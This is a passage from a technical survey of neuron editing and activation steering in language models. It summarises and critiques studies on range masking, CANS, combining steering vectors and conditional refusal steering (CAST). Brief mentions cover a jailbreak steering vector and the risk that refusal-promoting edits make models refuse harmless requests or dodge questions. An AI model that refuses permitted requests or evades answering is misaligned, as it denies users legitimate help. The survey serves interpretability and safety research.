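The selection method also doesn't test whether a neuron serves anything besides the trait. Zheng and colleagues call the neurons for a trait and its opposite mutually exclusive, but that follows from the definition, since a difference can't be both positive and negative. In the first layer they edited, an average of 29% of neurons passed the 0.8 threshold, so the 0.5% limit narrowed the selection more than the threshold did. The smaller losses may come mainly from changing about one-fifteenth as many neurons. Some losses remained large, such as a 13-point drop on GSM8K from weakening extraversion, or 18 points in a variant that gives more weight to the neurons with the clearest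 differences. Zheng and colleagues suggest excluding neurons that correlate with reasoning, which would come closer to leaving shared neurons unchanged.

### Acting only within a range

When most of a concept's neurons are shared, excluding them all would leave little to edit. Haider and colleagues found that a shared neuron often has different typical activations for different concepts, and designed range masking to exploit this. For each selected neuron, they compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its activation on texts with the target concept. When the model runs, they replace the activation $h$ with

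$$h'=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \mu-2.5\sigma\le h\le\mu+2.5\sigma,\\ h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is a simple gate, with a fixed rule for each neuron where later methods learn one.

Suppose a neuron's activation on hateful texts has a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Its range for hate speech is 3.0 to 5.0, which covers about 99% of hateful texts if activations are normally distributed, as they roughly are in practice. On harmless texts in the past tense, suppose the mean is 2.8 and the standard deviation is the same. The past-tense range is 1.8 to 3.8, which overlaps the hate-speech range between 3.0 and 3.8. About 31% of the harmless past-tense texts have an activation above 3.0. Range masking zeroes the neuron on those texts and leaves it unchanged on the other 69%, while ordinary ablation zeroes it on all of them.

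The two means in this example are three standard deviations apart. If they were one standard deviation apart, range masking would zero the neuron on 93% of the past-tense texts. This share would fall below 1% only if the means were about five standard deviations apart.

Haider and colleagues tested the method on text classification, editing a single layer near the end of each model. They again counted each component of the layer's output as a neuron. DBPedia-14 sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, and AG-News sorts news stories into world, sports, business, and science and technology. For each category, they edited the 50% of neurons with the largest activations in GPT-2 and the top 30% in Llama-3.2-3B. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

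| Model and dataset | Target class, always zeroed | Target class, range only | Other classes, always zeroed | Other classes, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |
| Llama, AG-News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |

Range masking removed the target class almost as thoroughly as ordinary ablation and did less harm to the other classes. In GPT-2 on DBPedia-14 the side effects nearly disappeared, but in Llama accuracy on the other classes still fell by two-thirds. The ranges overlap much more in Llama: when Haider and colleagues compared pairs of DBPedia-14 classes on each neuron, the overlap was below 25% in 67% of comparisons for GPT-2 and 27% for Llama. They had fine-tuned GPT-2 on these labels, which probably reduced the overlap between classes, whereas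 they gave Llama a few examples in its prompt.

Accuracy also doesn't capture all of the damage. In GPT-2 on AG-News, the average probability of the correct answer for the other classes fell by 22 points with range masking and 16 with ordinary ablation. The worst case was removing science and technology, which lowered that probability by 51 points with range masking and 4 with ordinary ablation. Accuracy on the other classes also fell more with range masking, by 8.0 points compared with 2.4. Ordinary ablation zeroes the same neurons for every text, while range masking zeroes a different subset each time, and later computations may handle some of the resulting states poorly.

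On film reviews, which have only two classes, range masking barely helped. In Llama, the non-target class lost an average of 38 points, compared with 39 when the neurons were always off. Range masking worked better on pronouns in Wikipedia sentences. When it was used to remove "she" and "her" from Llama's predictions, the other pronouns lost 3 points instead of 28, but "she" and "her" also lost less, 69 points instead of 77.

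Range masking has a further problem with concepts that can occur together, such as hate speech and past tense. Suppose the neuron in the example starts from 1.6, hate speech adds 2.4 and past tense adds 1.2. The neuron's activation then averages 5.2 on hateful past-tense texts, above the range of 3.0 to 5.0, so range masking misses about 69% of them. Setting the range using equal numbers of hateful texts in both tenses would widen it to about 2.8 to 6.4, but range masking would then zero the neuron on half of the harmless past-tense texts. Every text in DBPedia-14 and AG-News belongs to exactly one class, so the experiments on them couldn't reveal this problem.

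### Scaling instead of zeroing

Haider and colleagues also tried reducing activations without setting them all to zero. Fixed scaling multiplies every selected activation by the same factor, which the paper gives as 0.5 in one place and 0.125 in another. Adaptive scaling changes typical activations the most. Within the range, it replaces $h$ with

$$h'=0.5\,\frac{|h-\mu|}{2.5\sigma}\,h,$$

which is zero at the mean and half the original activation at either end of the range. These are the results for Llama on DBPedia-14, with accuracy losses in percentage points:

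| Change to the selected neurons | Target class | Other classes | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, always | 99 | 91 | 5.2 |
| Zero, range only | 99 | 66 | 0.9 |
| Fixed scaling, always | 71 | 32 | 3.2 |
| Fixed scaling, range only | 70 | 23 | 0.7 |
| Adaptive scaling, range only | 69 | 19 | 0.5 |

(The accuracy figures for zeroing leave out the most extreme classes, while those for scaling average all 14.)

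Scaling affected the other classes less than zeroing within a range did, even when scaling was applied to every activation. But its effect on the target was also nearly 30 points smaller. The three scaling methods had almost the same effect on the target, so the drop from 32 to 19 points in their effect on other classes is a gain in selectivity.

The range matters more for perplexity, measured here on Wikipedia text, where the intact model has a perplexity of 7.0. Part of that advantage may arise because the range rules seldom apply. Haider and colleagues set the ranges at the token where the model is about to name a class, and activations elsewhere in ordinary text may often fall outside them.

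### Activation ranges in SAE features

Adaptive scaling takes no account of where the other concepts' activations lie. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, introduced a rule that does. It estimates how common each activation is under every concept, and from this computes the probability that the activation came from the target:

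$$\pi(h)=\frac{f_{\text{target}}(h)}{\sum_c f_c(h)},$$

where $f_c$ is the distribution of the neuron's activation on texts with concept $c$. Within 2.5 standard deviations of the target's mean, the rule multiplies the activation by $1-\pi(h)$. Applied to the neuron from the earlier example, with hate speech as the target and past tense as the only other concept, the three rules give:

| Original activation | Range masking | Adaptive scaling | Probability rule |
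|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (typical of hate speech) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3.4 (equally likely under both) | 0 | 1.02 | 1.70 |
| 3.1 (more typical of past tense) | 0 | 1.40 | 2.80 |
| 2.8 (outside the hate speech range) | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The probability rule makes almost no change at 3.1, where the activation probably reflects past tense. Range masking sets it to zero.

Fereidouni and colleagues compared these rules on plain neurons and on SAE features, mainly in Gemma-2-2B. They first scored how well activations separate the concepts, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. On DBPedia-14, plain neurons averaged 0.41, and the features of an SAE with about 65,000 units averaged 0.68. SAE features are therefore easier to divide into ranges but still respond to several concepts.

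The next table shows selective loss in percentage points. Selective loss is the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on other concepts. AurA is an older method that scales each neuron by a single factor, based on how well the neuron's activation distinguishes the target from everything else.

| Method | AG-News, neurons | AG-News, SAE | DBPedia-14, neurons | DBPedia-14, SAE |
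|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, always | 10 | 60 | 17 | 28 |
| Range masking | 8 | 59 | 17 | 25 |
| AurA | 11 | 58 | 9 | 36 |
| Probability rule | 35 | 60 | 11 | 40 |

Range masking was no more selective than ordinary ablation on plain neurons, which weakens the case for it in models like Gemma. But it raised perplexity much less, by 1.0 in the AG-News test compared with 17 for ordinary ablation. The probability rule raised perplexity the least in all 25 comparisons of this kind.

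AurA scales each feature by a single factor, whatever its activation. With SAE features, it was still about as selective as the probability rule, and it had the highest selective loss in 14 of the 25 comparisons. When features separate the concepts fairly well, a good factor for each feature may achieve most of what editing a range of activations can. Taking individual activations into account helps more when neurons serve several concepts, and the probability rule beat AurA on plain neurons in all five datasets.

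The separation score also predicted how selective an edit would be, with a correlation of 0.77 for the four partial methods and 0.66 for ordinary ablation. The score is therefore a promising check before any intervention, since shared neuron lists predict side effects poorly. But the correlation pools plain neurons with SAE features, and the SAEs tend to score higher on both measures, so it may be weaker evidence about which concepts within one model are safe to edit.

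### A budget for side effects

Range methods need labelled texts for the target concept, and the probability rule also needs them for every other concept. *CANS* (Capability-Preserving Neuron Steering; Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead protects the model's behaviour on ordinary text, without labels. It multiplies each feed-forward neuron's activation by a separate factor $1+\Delta_j$, chosen using two measurements per neuron.

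The benefit $g_j$ is the rate at which the desired behaviour increases as neuron $j$ is scaled up. Wu and colleagues measure the behaviour by the probability of chosen words, such as "not ethical" in a refusal, which they want to make more likely, or an insult, which they want to make less likely. The cost $F_j$ reflects how strongly scaling the neuron changes the model's predictions for continuations of Wikipedia passages. CANS then solves

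$$\max_{\Delta}\sum_j g_j\Delta_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12\sum_j(F_j+\lambda)\Delta_j^2\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the budget for side effects and $\lambda$ is a constant that prevents huge changes to neurons with almost no measured cost. The solution has a closed form, so it needs no training:

$$\Delta_j=c\,\frac{g_j}{F_j+\lambda},\qquad c=\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{\sum_k g_k^2/(F_k+\lambda)}}.$$

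For example, take two neurons with a benefit of 1 each and costs, including $\lambda$, of 1 and 4. With a budget of 0.1, CANS scales them by 1.4 and 1.1, for a total benefit of 0.5. Scaling both by 1.2 would use the same budget but give a benefit of only 0.4. CANS thus reduces the change to a shared neuron in proportion to its cost, and doesn't have to include or exclude any neuron entirely.

For safety and toxicity, Wu and colleagues kept the scaling factors between 0.25 and 1.75. They built the factors into the model's weights, which adds no computation when the model runs but applies the same change to every text. They compared CANS with fine-tuning, a steering vector and several neuron methods. One baseline, "gradient only", picks neurons by their benefit alone and scales them all equally. They measured capability as the average score on tests of instruction following, reasoning and knowledge.

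| Target and model | Unwanted outputs: intact | Gradient only | CANS | Capability change: gradient only | CANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, Llama-3-8B | 14.0% | 1.3% | 1.0% | −8.6 | −3.6 |
| Harmful requests, Qwen3-4B | 15.5% | 1.5% | 1.8% | −2.9 | −1.1 |
| Toxicity, Llama-2-7B | 37.3% | 17.0% | 16.5% | −0.3 | +1.4 |
| Toxicity, Qwen3-4B | 19.2% | 4.3% | 1.0% | −1.7 | +0.5 |
| False answers, Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 3.3% | 0.8% | −4.3 | −0.1 |
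| False answers, Qwen3-4B | 32.5% | 30.0% | 29.8% | −0.4 | +0.1 |

CANS preserved more capability in every comparison, usually with an equal or larger effect on the target. Some older methods reduced capability far more. AurA, for example, stopped all harmful answers in Llama-3-8B, but capability fell from 68.9 to 12.3. However, Wu and colleagues show each steering method at the setting with the fewest unwanted outputs, so the older methods might offer a better compromise at weaker settings.

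The capability average also leaves out some likely side effects. It doesn't include refusals of harmless requests, which a method that promotes refusal words could easily increase. A model can also give fewer false answers by declining to answer, and one of the responses CANS promoted was "I don't know".

The budget also does not protect any particular concept. An edit to reduce hate speech could change how the model chooses pronouns while barely affecting its predictions on Wikipedia text. The same formula would work with effects measured on texts about gender, past tense or any other concept the developer wants to preserve, but Wu and colleagues tested it only with general text.

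Wu and colleagues list as a limitation that the cost formula treats neurons separately. If two neurons have identical effects on the output, changing both by the same amount has twice the predicted cost, and changing ten such neurons has ten times the predicted cost. Wu and colleagues checked the formula by halving the activations of 8,000 neurons at a time. Nearly all the predictions were within 20% of the measured change, so such interactions were apparently small in those checks.

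Wu and colleagues also applied CANS to Llama-3.1-8B in sequence, targeting false answers, then toxicity, then harmful requests. Each step improved its own target, and the model lost less capability overall than with fine-tuning in the same order. They recalculated the benefits before each step but reused the original model's estimates of how much each neuron matters for everything else, although earlier edits can change this.

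## Steering several concepts at the same time

Wu and colleagues applied CANS to three targets by making the edits one after another. Most experiments that control several concepts at once use steering vectors instead of neuron edits, because vectors are easy to combine by addition. The results of these experiments are still relevant to neurons, since any change to a feed-forward neuron also adds a vector to the residual stream.

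### From a vector to a pattern of neurons

If an edit changes the activation of each neuron $j$ by $\Delta m_j$, it adds the vector

$$\Delta x=\sum_j \Delta m_j\,v_j$$

to the stream. Han, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Paradigm of Concept Editing in Large Language Models*, work in the opposite direction. They start from a change to the stream and ask which changes in one layer's neurons would have produced it. They then rank the neurons by how much each activation would have to change, relative to its original value.

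In gpt2-large, $\Delta x$ has 1,280 components and a layer has 5,120 neurons, so infinitely many patterns of neuron changes give the same vector, and most of them involve nearly every neuron in the layer. The ranking also favours neurons with activations close to zero, because it divides each change by the activation. So although zeroing ten neurons defines a vector for each text, a steering vector doesn't identify ten hate speech neurons.

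Zeroing a neuron removes a vector that varies from text to text, whereas an ordinary steering vector is fixed. Zeroing also can't remove more than the neuron was contributing, while a steering vector can be any length. Findings about how directions overlap should therefore apply to neurons better than findings about how strong an intervention a model tolerates.

Steering vectors also tend to be more effective than scaling selected neurons. Han, Wu and colleagues used both methods to strengthen six emotions in two models and had GPT-4 judge whether the text had become more emotional. In a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, vectors succeeded on 83% of test sentences and neuron scaling on 34%. In a deep layer the rates were 62% and 47%, and in a deep layer of Gemma-2-2B they were almost equal. Scaling neurons mostly raised the probability of the emotion word itself, not of its synonyms. If several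 concepts are hard to combine with vectors, there is little reason to expect neuron edits of this kind to do better.

### Adding three vectors

Deng (2026), in *GEMS*, tested what goes wrong when vectors are added without precautions. The test used Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a 32-layer model, and three vectors labelled empathy, accountability and minimalism. To make each vector, Deng averaged the model's activations over a short statement expressing the concept, subtracted the average over an unfinished company memo, and scaled the difference to length 1. Deng then added all three vectors to the attention output at 12 consecutive layers. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 15 to 22 at strength 0.05, to 100 at 0.1 and to about 128,000 at 0.5.

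Deng measured two symptoms at a steering strength of 0.5. The norm, or length, of the residual stream grew from 1.09 times its normal value after the first steered layer to 2.3 times after the sixth and 3.4 times after the tenth. Later layers never receive states this large in training. The probability of the most likely next token also fell, from 43% to 11%.

The second symptom was a loss of alignment, measured as the cosine between the model's final state and each vector. When each vector was added alone, its cosine was 0.64 to 0.66. With all three added, the cosines fell to between 0.38 and 0.43. Deng attributes this to interference between similar directions, since the vectors had pairwise cosines of 0.74 to 0.87.

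Two vectors of length 1 are enough to see what similarity does. Suppose A and B have a cosine of 0.8. Their sum has length

$$\sqrt{1+1+2\times0.8}=1.90,$$

compared with 1.41 if they were orthogonal, so similar vectors lengthen the stream more. Orthogonalising B means subtracting its component along A, which leaves a vector of length $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$. One can then use this remainder as it is or scale it back up to length 1. The table shows how far each version pushes the model along the original A and B.

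| What one adds | Push along A | Push along B | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.90 |
| A + remainder of B | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| A + remainder of B, scaled to length 1 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.41 |

Orthogonalising counts the shared part of the two vectors once instead of twice, and it makes the result depend on which vector comes first. Starting with B would swap the two middle columns, so a developer steering for politeness and formality would get a different mixture if they reversed the order. A third vector with the same cosine to each of the first two would keep only 0.54 of its length.

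The same geometry casts doubt on Deng's explanation for the second symptom. Three unit vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.8 have a sum of length 2.79, and that sum has a cosine of 0.93 with each of them. Addition alone should have increased the alignment with every vector. The drop has to come from how the rest of the model responds to the sum, and at this strength the model had already broken down. Deng treats the two symptoms as independent causes of collapse, but the second may be a consequence of steering too strongly. Scaling the sum of all three vectors down to the length of a single vector would help to separate the two, but Deng reports no such test.

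### What prevents the collapse

GEMS, the method Deng proposes, changes only the attention output $a$ at each of the 12 layers. It orthogonalises the vectors against $a$ and against each other, scales them to length 1, and replaces $a$ with

$$a'=\lVert a\rVert\Big(w_0u+\sum_i w_i e_i\Big),\qquad w_0^2+\sum_i w_i^2=1,$$

where $u$ is the direction of $a$ and the $e_i$ are the orthogonalised vectors. The condition on the weights keeps the length of the attention output the same. Deng used weights of 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04, which leaves $w_0=0.989$. This turns the attention output by at most 8.6 degrees. The turn is largest at a middle layer and shrinks towards both ends of the range.

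Deng then tested the instruction-tuned version of the model on the first 50 problems of GSM8K, removing one part of the method at a time.

| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No steering | 46 of 50 (92%) |
| GEMS | 49 of 50 (98%) |
| GEMS without orthogonalising | 46 of 50 (92%) |
| GEMS with equal strength at all 12 layers | 48 of 50 (96%) |
| GEMS applied to the whole layer's output | 2 of 50 (4%) |
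| Plain addition | 2 of 50 (4%) |

With 50 problems, only the difference between working and broken models is clear, because two equally good versions would differ by three or more answers about a third of the time. The apparent improvement over the unsteered model also has little to do with arithmetic. It comes from three problems on which the unsteered model looped until it reached its 8,000-token limit.

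Orthogonalising evidently isn't needed to prevent the collapse. Without it, the model still solved as many problems as when unsteered, and perplexity on Wikipedia text was 15.5, compared with 15.2 for the full method and about 25,000 for plain addition. Keeping the norm constant isn't enough to prevent the collapse, since the version applied to the whole layer's output also kept it constant and failed. Deng attributes this failure to disruption of the factual knowledge in the feed-forward blocks, but this version also makes a much larger change. Turning the attention output by a few degrees affects only one of the terms in the residual stream, whereas turning the whole stream at 12 layers in a row could rotate it by more than 50 degrees.

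The GSM8K results show that the model still works, but not that it expresses all three traits. To test for the traits, Deng found the 50 tokens that each vector promoted most when used alone, then measured their total probability with all three vectors active. Across two sets of three vectors, this probability rose on 58% to 88% of prompts, compared with an average of 48% for random vectors. However, the average probability fell slightly for two of the six vectors, so the evidence for joint control is weaker than the evidence that the model still works.

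Deng also reports that, without orthogonalising, the first direction accounted for 60% to 70% of the combined signal. The measurement would give a similar figure in any case, because it counts everything the vectors share as part of the first one. With cosines of 0.8 and Deng's weights, the first direction's share would be 73% from the geometry alone.

### Similar concepts or similar prompts

High cosines between vectors need not mean that the model represents the concepts similarly. Deng subtracted the same memo from all three statements, so each vector has the form $s_i-b$ with the same $b$. Suppose the activations for the three statements and the memo are unrelated and equally long, apart from what all text has in common. The vectors would still have a cosine of

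$$\frac{\lVert b\rVert^2}{\lVert s\rVert^2+\lVert b\rVert^2}=0.5.$$

The statements themselves could account for much of the remaining similarity between the vectors. All three are abstract, emphatic pronouncements about admitting failure, and the memo is not. A fourth vector, made from an equally emphatic statement about volcanoes and the same memo, would show how much of the similarity is unrelated to empathy or accountability, but Deng reports no such control. If the similarity comes from the prompts, orthogonalising removes it from the second and third vectors but leaves it in the first, which also has the largest weight. Giving each concept its own matched negative examples would avoid the problem.

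Other studies also link similarity between vectors to problems with combining them. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of 0.87 between vectors for coordination and power. Its method transforms the space so that steering along one vector changes only that vector's coordinate. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026), vectors for output language and for jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training) were almost orthogonal and worked well together. The vectors for output language and conciseness were less orthogonal and worked together less consistently. The paper conjectures that cosine similarity predicts which vectors can be combined. Two pairs are too few to establish this, particularly because the concepts also differ in how easy they are to steer.

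### Learning how to combine

GEMS needs no training beyond extracting the vectors. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, instead train the vectors together. Their method, MAT-Steer, replaces the activation $a$ of a token with

$$a'=a+\sum_t G_t(a)\,\theta_t,\qquad G_t(a)=\sigma(w_t\cdot a+b_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ is the vector for concept $t$ and $\sigma$ here is the logistic function, so the gate $G_t$ lies between 0 and 1. Training moves the activations of undesirable answers towards those of desirable ones. Penalties keep the gates closed on answers that are already good, open few gates at a time on the others, and push the vectors towards being orthogonal. A final step restores the activation's norm. All of this happens at a single layer.

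Steering Llama-3.1-8B for truthfulness, toxicity and bias together, Nguyen and colleagues improved accuracy on a multiple-choice test for each.

| Test | Unsteered | Best other steering method | MAT-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49.9% | 58.6% | 61.9% |
| Toxicity | 48.1% | 54.7% | 57.6% |
| Bias | 51.8% | 58.1% | 60.3% |

The gates seem to matter more than the geometry. Truthfulness scores fell by 4.6 points without the penalty for steering good answers and by 3.9 without the penalty for opening many gates, compared with 2.3 without orthogonality. Removing the final rescaling lowered scores by only 2.1 points, so a growing norm is a much smaller problem when a method steers one layer and leaves most tokens nearly unchanged. On toxic sentences, the toxicity gate averaged 0.61 and the other gates averaged 0.14.

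These tests measure one concept per question, but making a single text satisfy several demands is harder. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by steering written answers for five qualities, including helpfulness and coherence. GPT-4o rated MAT-Steer's answer above that of the best other steering method in 56% of comparisons. Each comparison was decided by the average over the five qualities, so MAT-Steer could win even if it made one of them worse.

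*Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) replaces fixed vectors with K-Steering, a method that trains one small non-linear network to recognise all the concepts from the model's activations. To steer, it changes the activations in the direction that most increases the network's scores for the chosen concepts. This direction depends on both the current activations and the chosen concepts, so the method can in principle account for how the concepts interact.

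Oozeer and colleagues tested combinations of up to three tones from a set of six, and up to three debating styles from a set of ten. They measured success as the average increase in the probability that a second, similar network gave to the wanted labels. For debating styles in OLMo-2-7B, K-Steering achieved 0.56 with one style, 0.25 with two and 0.09 with three. Averaging ordinary steering vectors achieved 0.43, 0.24 and 0.04.

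Part of this decline comes from the measure itself, because the network's probabilities sum to 1 over all labels, so two labels can average at most 0.5 and three at most 0.33. Relative to that maximum, K-Steering does about as well with two styles as with one, and about half as well with three. The comparison with ordinary vectors is also weaker with more labels. Oozeer and colleagues had a language model judge the combinations where the two methods differed most. Its choice of the better method matched the network's in eight of ten cases with one or two labels, but in only two of five with three. When they steered at every layer, neither method was clearly better.

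Another approach is to keep the vectors and search for their weights. *Steer2Adapt* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts with five vectors for a domain. For safety, these include fairness, refusal and lawfulness. The method then uses 12 examples of a task to search for weights that correct the model's mistakes while preserving its correct answers. Performance improved by an average of 8.2% across nine tasks and three models.

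This is joint control in a weaker sense, because the five vectors all serve one goal and none has its own target. It is still a useful example of entanglement. To improve scores on a test of social bias, the search gave the most weight to honesty and reduced fairness, so adding the vector whose name best fits the goal can evidently be a mistake.

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, steer the model through its input instead of changing its internal activations directly. For each behaviour, such as answering in French, they train one artificial input token to have the same effect as the written instruction. They then freeze these tokens and use pairs of behaviours to train another token that means "and". Their 15 behaviours cover language, length, letter case and number of sentences, all of which a program can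 check. The table gives the share of Qwen3-8B's responses that satisfied every requested behaviour. In the columns marked "new", at least one behaviour was absent when they trained the "and" token.

| Method | Two behaviours | Two, new | Three behaviours | Three, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added steering vectors | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Merged fine-tuned models | 81.5% | 44.8% | 58.4% | 17.6% |
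| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Steering tokens | 90.9% | 76.9% | 83.1% | 59.5% |
| Tokens and instructions | 92.2% | 76.3% | 87.9% | 62.9% |

Success rates would fall somewhat from two behaviours to three even without interference. If a model satisfied each request 90% of the time independently, it would satisfy two 81% of the time and three 73%. The near-zero scores for added vectors are also poor evidence about whether vectors can be combined. A direction in activation space is unlikely to encode a limit of 50 words, and the steered model's few successful responses scored 1.1 out of 5 for quality, so steering had apparently broken the model.

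Many steering studies leave out the more important comparison, which is with written instructions. In Qwen3-8B, the tokens outperformed instructions by about five points on new combinations, but they did slightly worse in Llama and Gemma models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Using both together usually worked best. Accuracy on three behaviours varied by 25 points between the best and worst token orders, compared with 18 points for instructions. A developer who only wants several visible properties in the output may therefore gain little from steering activations. The case for steering is stronger where instructions are unreliable, for instance because a user can persuade the model to ignore them.

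### Thirty-six writing preferences

The broadest test of combining ordinary vectors is less encouraging. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, extracted vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as formal tone, rhetorical questions and rhyme. Unlike Deng, they gave each preference its own positive and negative examples. They used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and for each vector they chose the layer and strength with the strongest expression of the trait that kept the text's coherence at 75 out of 100 or better. They then compared four ways to combine vectors:

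- Orthogonalise the vectors, then add them at their tuned strengths.
- Apply each vector at a different layer, again at its tuned strength.
- Average the vectors at their tuned strengths.
- Scale the vectors to length 1, average them and multiply by a common strength, at either layer 16 or layer 20.

Every method produced considerably weaker trait expression when steering two traits at once than when using each vector alone. Language models rated both trait expression and coherence on a scale from 0 to 100.

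| Method | Expression lost, Qwen | Coherence, Qwen | Expression lost, Llama | Coherence, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned average | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Equal lengths, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Equal lengths, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

Subbiah and colleagues combined up to four steering vectors on 225 summarising and email-writing tasks. For every method, expression of the target concepts fell as they added vectors. With four vectors, most methods scored zero or below on a scale from −2 to 2.

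The methods seem to fail in two different ways. Orthogonalising and using different layers both apply each vector at nearly full strength. Subbiah and colleagues had already tuned each strength to express the trait as much as possible while keeping the text coherent, so it is unsurprising that applying two vectors together makes the text incoherent. Averaging instead applies each of two orthogonal vectors at half strength, and each of four at a quarter. This would explain why coherence rose as they added more vectors of equal length. The common strength was too low for four traits, as Subbiah and colleagues themselves suggest.

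Even perfectly tuned strength would not remove the trade-off. Suppose a model tolerates a total push of length 1 in any direction. Two orthogonal vectors can then have a length of 0.71 each, three can have 0.58 and four 0.50, so each added trait weakens the others even if they don't interact. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.8 lose less strength, because a sum of length 1 still pushes 0.95 along each. But nearly all of that push is along their shared direction, which makes the two traits hard to tell apart in the output.

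Orthogonalising looks less useful here than its popularity suggests. It preserved the most expression in Llama but not in Qwen, and the text was incoherent in both models. The comparison is somewhat unclear because orthogonalising and tuned averaging only apply to vectors tuned to the same layer. For other pairs, both methods become the different-layers method. Subbiah and colleagues also don't report the cosines between the vectors or try restoring the norm, so their results don't show whether GEMS would have done better.

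### How additive effects fit with failed combinations

These failures seem to contradict the experiment by Mueller and colleagues, in which steering two SAE features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Several differences between the experiments can reconcile the results.

The first is strength, because weak interventions interact much less than strong ones. In Deng's perplexity figures, doubling the strength from 0.05 to 0.1 multiplied the rise in prediction loss by 4.9, and doubling it again multiplied the rise by 3.4. A linear response would have doubled the rise each time, and a quadratic one would have quadrupled it.

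If damage grows roughly with the square of the total push, that also explains why similarity between vectors matters. Three orthogonal vectors would do about three times as much damage as one, while three with pairwise cosines of 0.8 would do about 7.8 times as much, because their shared part adds up. Two features that separate concepts cleanly would cause much less of this extra damage.

The number of layers also matters. Mueller and colleagues changed one layer, whereas Deng changed 12, so each steered layer after the first received a state that earlier changes had already distorted. When a model writes text, it takes its own output as input, which can turn a slightly odd sentence into a repetitive one. Mueller and colleagues measured the effects with a probe before the model had written anything.

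Finally, side effects alone can weaken traits. If the vectors for formal tone and emotional intensity each raise their own trait by 60 points and lower the other by 15, each trait rises by only 45 points when both are on. That loss of 15 points is similar to the smallest one in the table from Subbiah and colleagues. They report how well each vector expresses its own trait but not how it affects the other, so their losses could come from side effects, interactions or badly chosen strengths. Better-separated directions would reduce side effects, while the remedy for interactions is to intervene more weakly or at fewer layers. If the strengths were badly chosen, the best settings probably depend on the text as well as on the number of traits.

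## Adapting neuron settings to each query

If the best settings depend on the text, something has to choose them while the model runs. Dynamic control of this kind needs four things:

- A signal, read from the model's activations, that a concept is present.
- A rule that turns the signal into a choice of neurons and strengths.
- A way to apply the change, such as scaling activations or adding a vector.
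- A check on the outcome, to see whether the target changed and the other concepts didn't.

Range masking covers the first three in a basic form, but the rule for each neuron depends only on that neuron's activation. A separate gate can use the activations of many neurons at once, which should identify a concept more reliably.

### A switch for the whole intervention

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced CAST, an early and simple gate. It uses an ordinary steering vector $v$, which makes the model refuse, and a condition vector $c$, which represents the prompts it should refuse. To find $c$, Lee and colleagues had a language model write 4,050 harmful prompts and paired each with an ordinary instruction from the Alpaca dataset. They took $c$ to be the direction along which the model's activations on these prompts varied most.

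CAST then compares the model's state $h$ at one layer with its projection onto $c$. Leaving out a small non-linear adjustment, the similarity is

$$s=\frac{|h\cdot c|}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}.$$

If $s$ is on the chosen side of a threshold, CAST adds a multiple of $v$ at several layers for the whole answer. Lee and colleagues searched for the layer, threshold and side that best separated their training prompts. In Hermes 2 Pro, for example, steering turns on when the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048. Thresholds must be tuned for each model, since useful values ranged from 0 to 0.1 in Hermes 2 Pro but from 0.4 to 0.6 for harmful prompts in Zephyr.

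They tested the method on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. The table shows how often three of their seven models refused.

| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, always steered | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, always steered | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8% | 100% | 90.7% | 0% | 96.4% | 2.2% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
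| Zephyr Beta | 35.8% | 99.3% | 88.2% | 0.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% |

If the prompts that CAST missed were otherwise typical, its switch turned on for about 81% of harmful prompts and 1.5% of harmless ones in Hermes 2 Pro. That separates the two groups well, but the harmless prompts were everyday instructions, so the test doesn't show how often CAST would refuse a harmless question about a sensitive subject.

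Lee and colleagues also combined conditions, so that a model refuses if a prompt contains hate speech or asks for a legal opinion. Rules can interfere with each other, as neuron edits can. When the researchers removed refusal for some categories and added it for others, the added refusals became less reliable.

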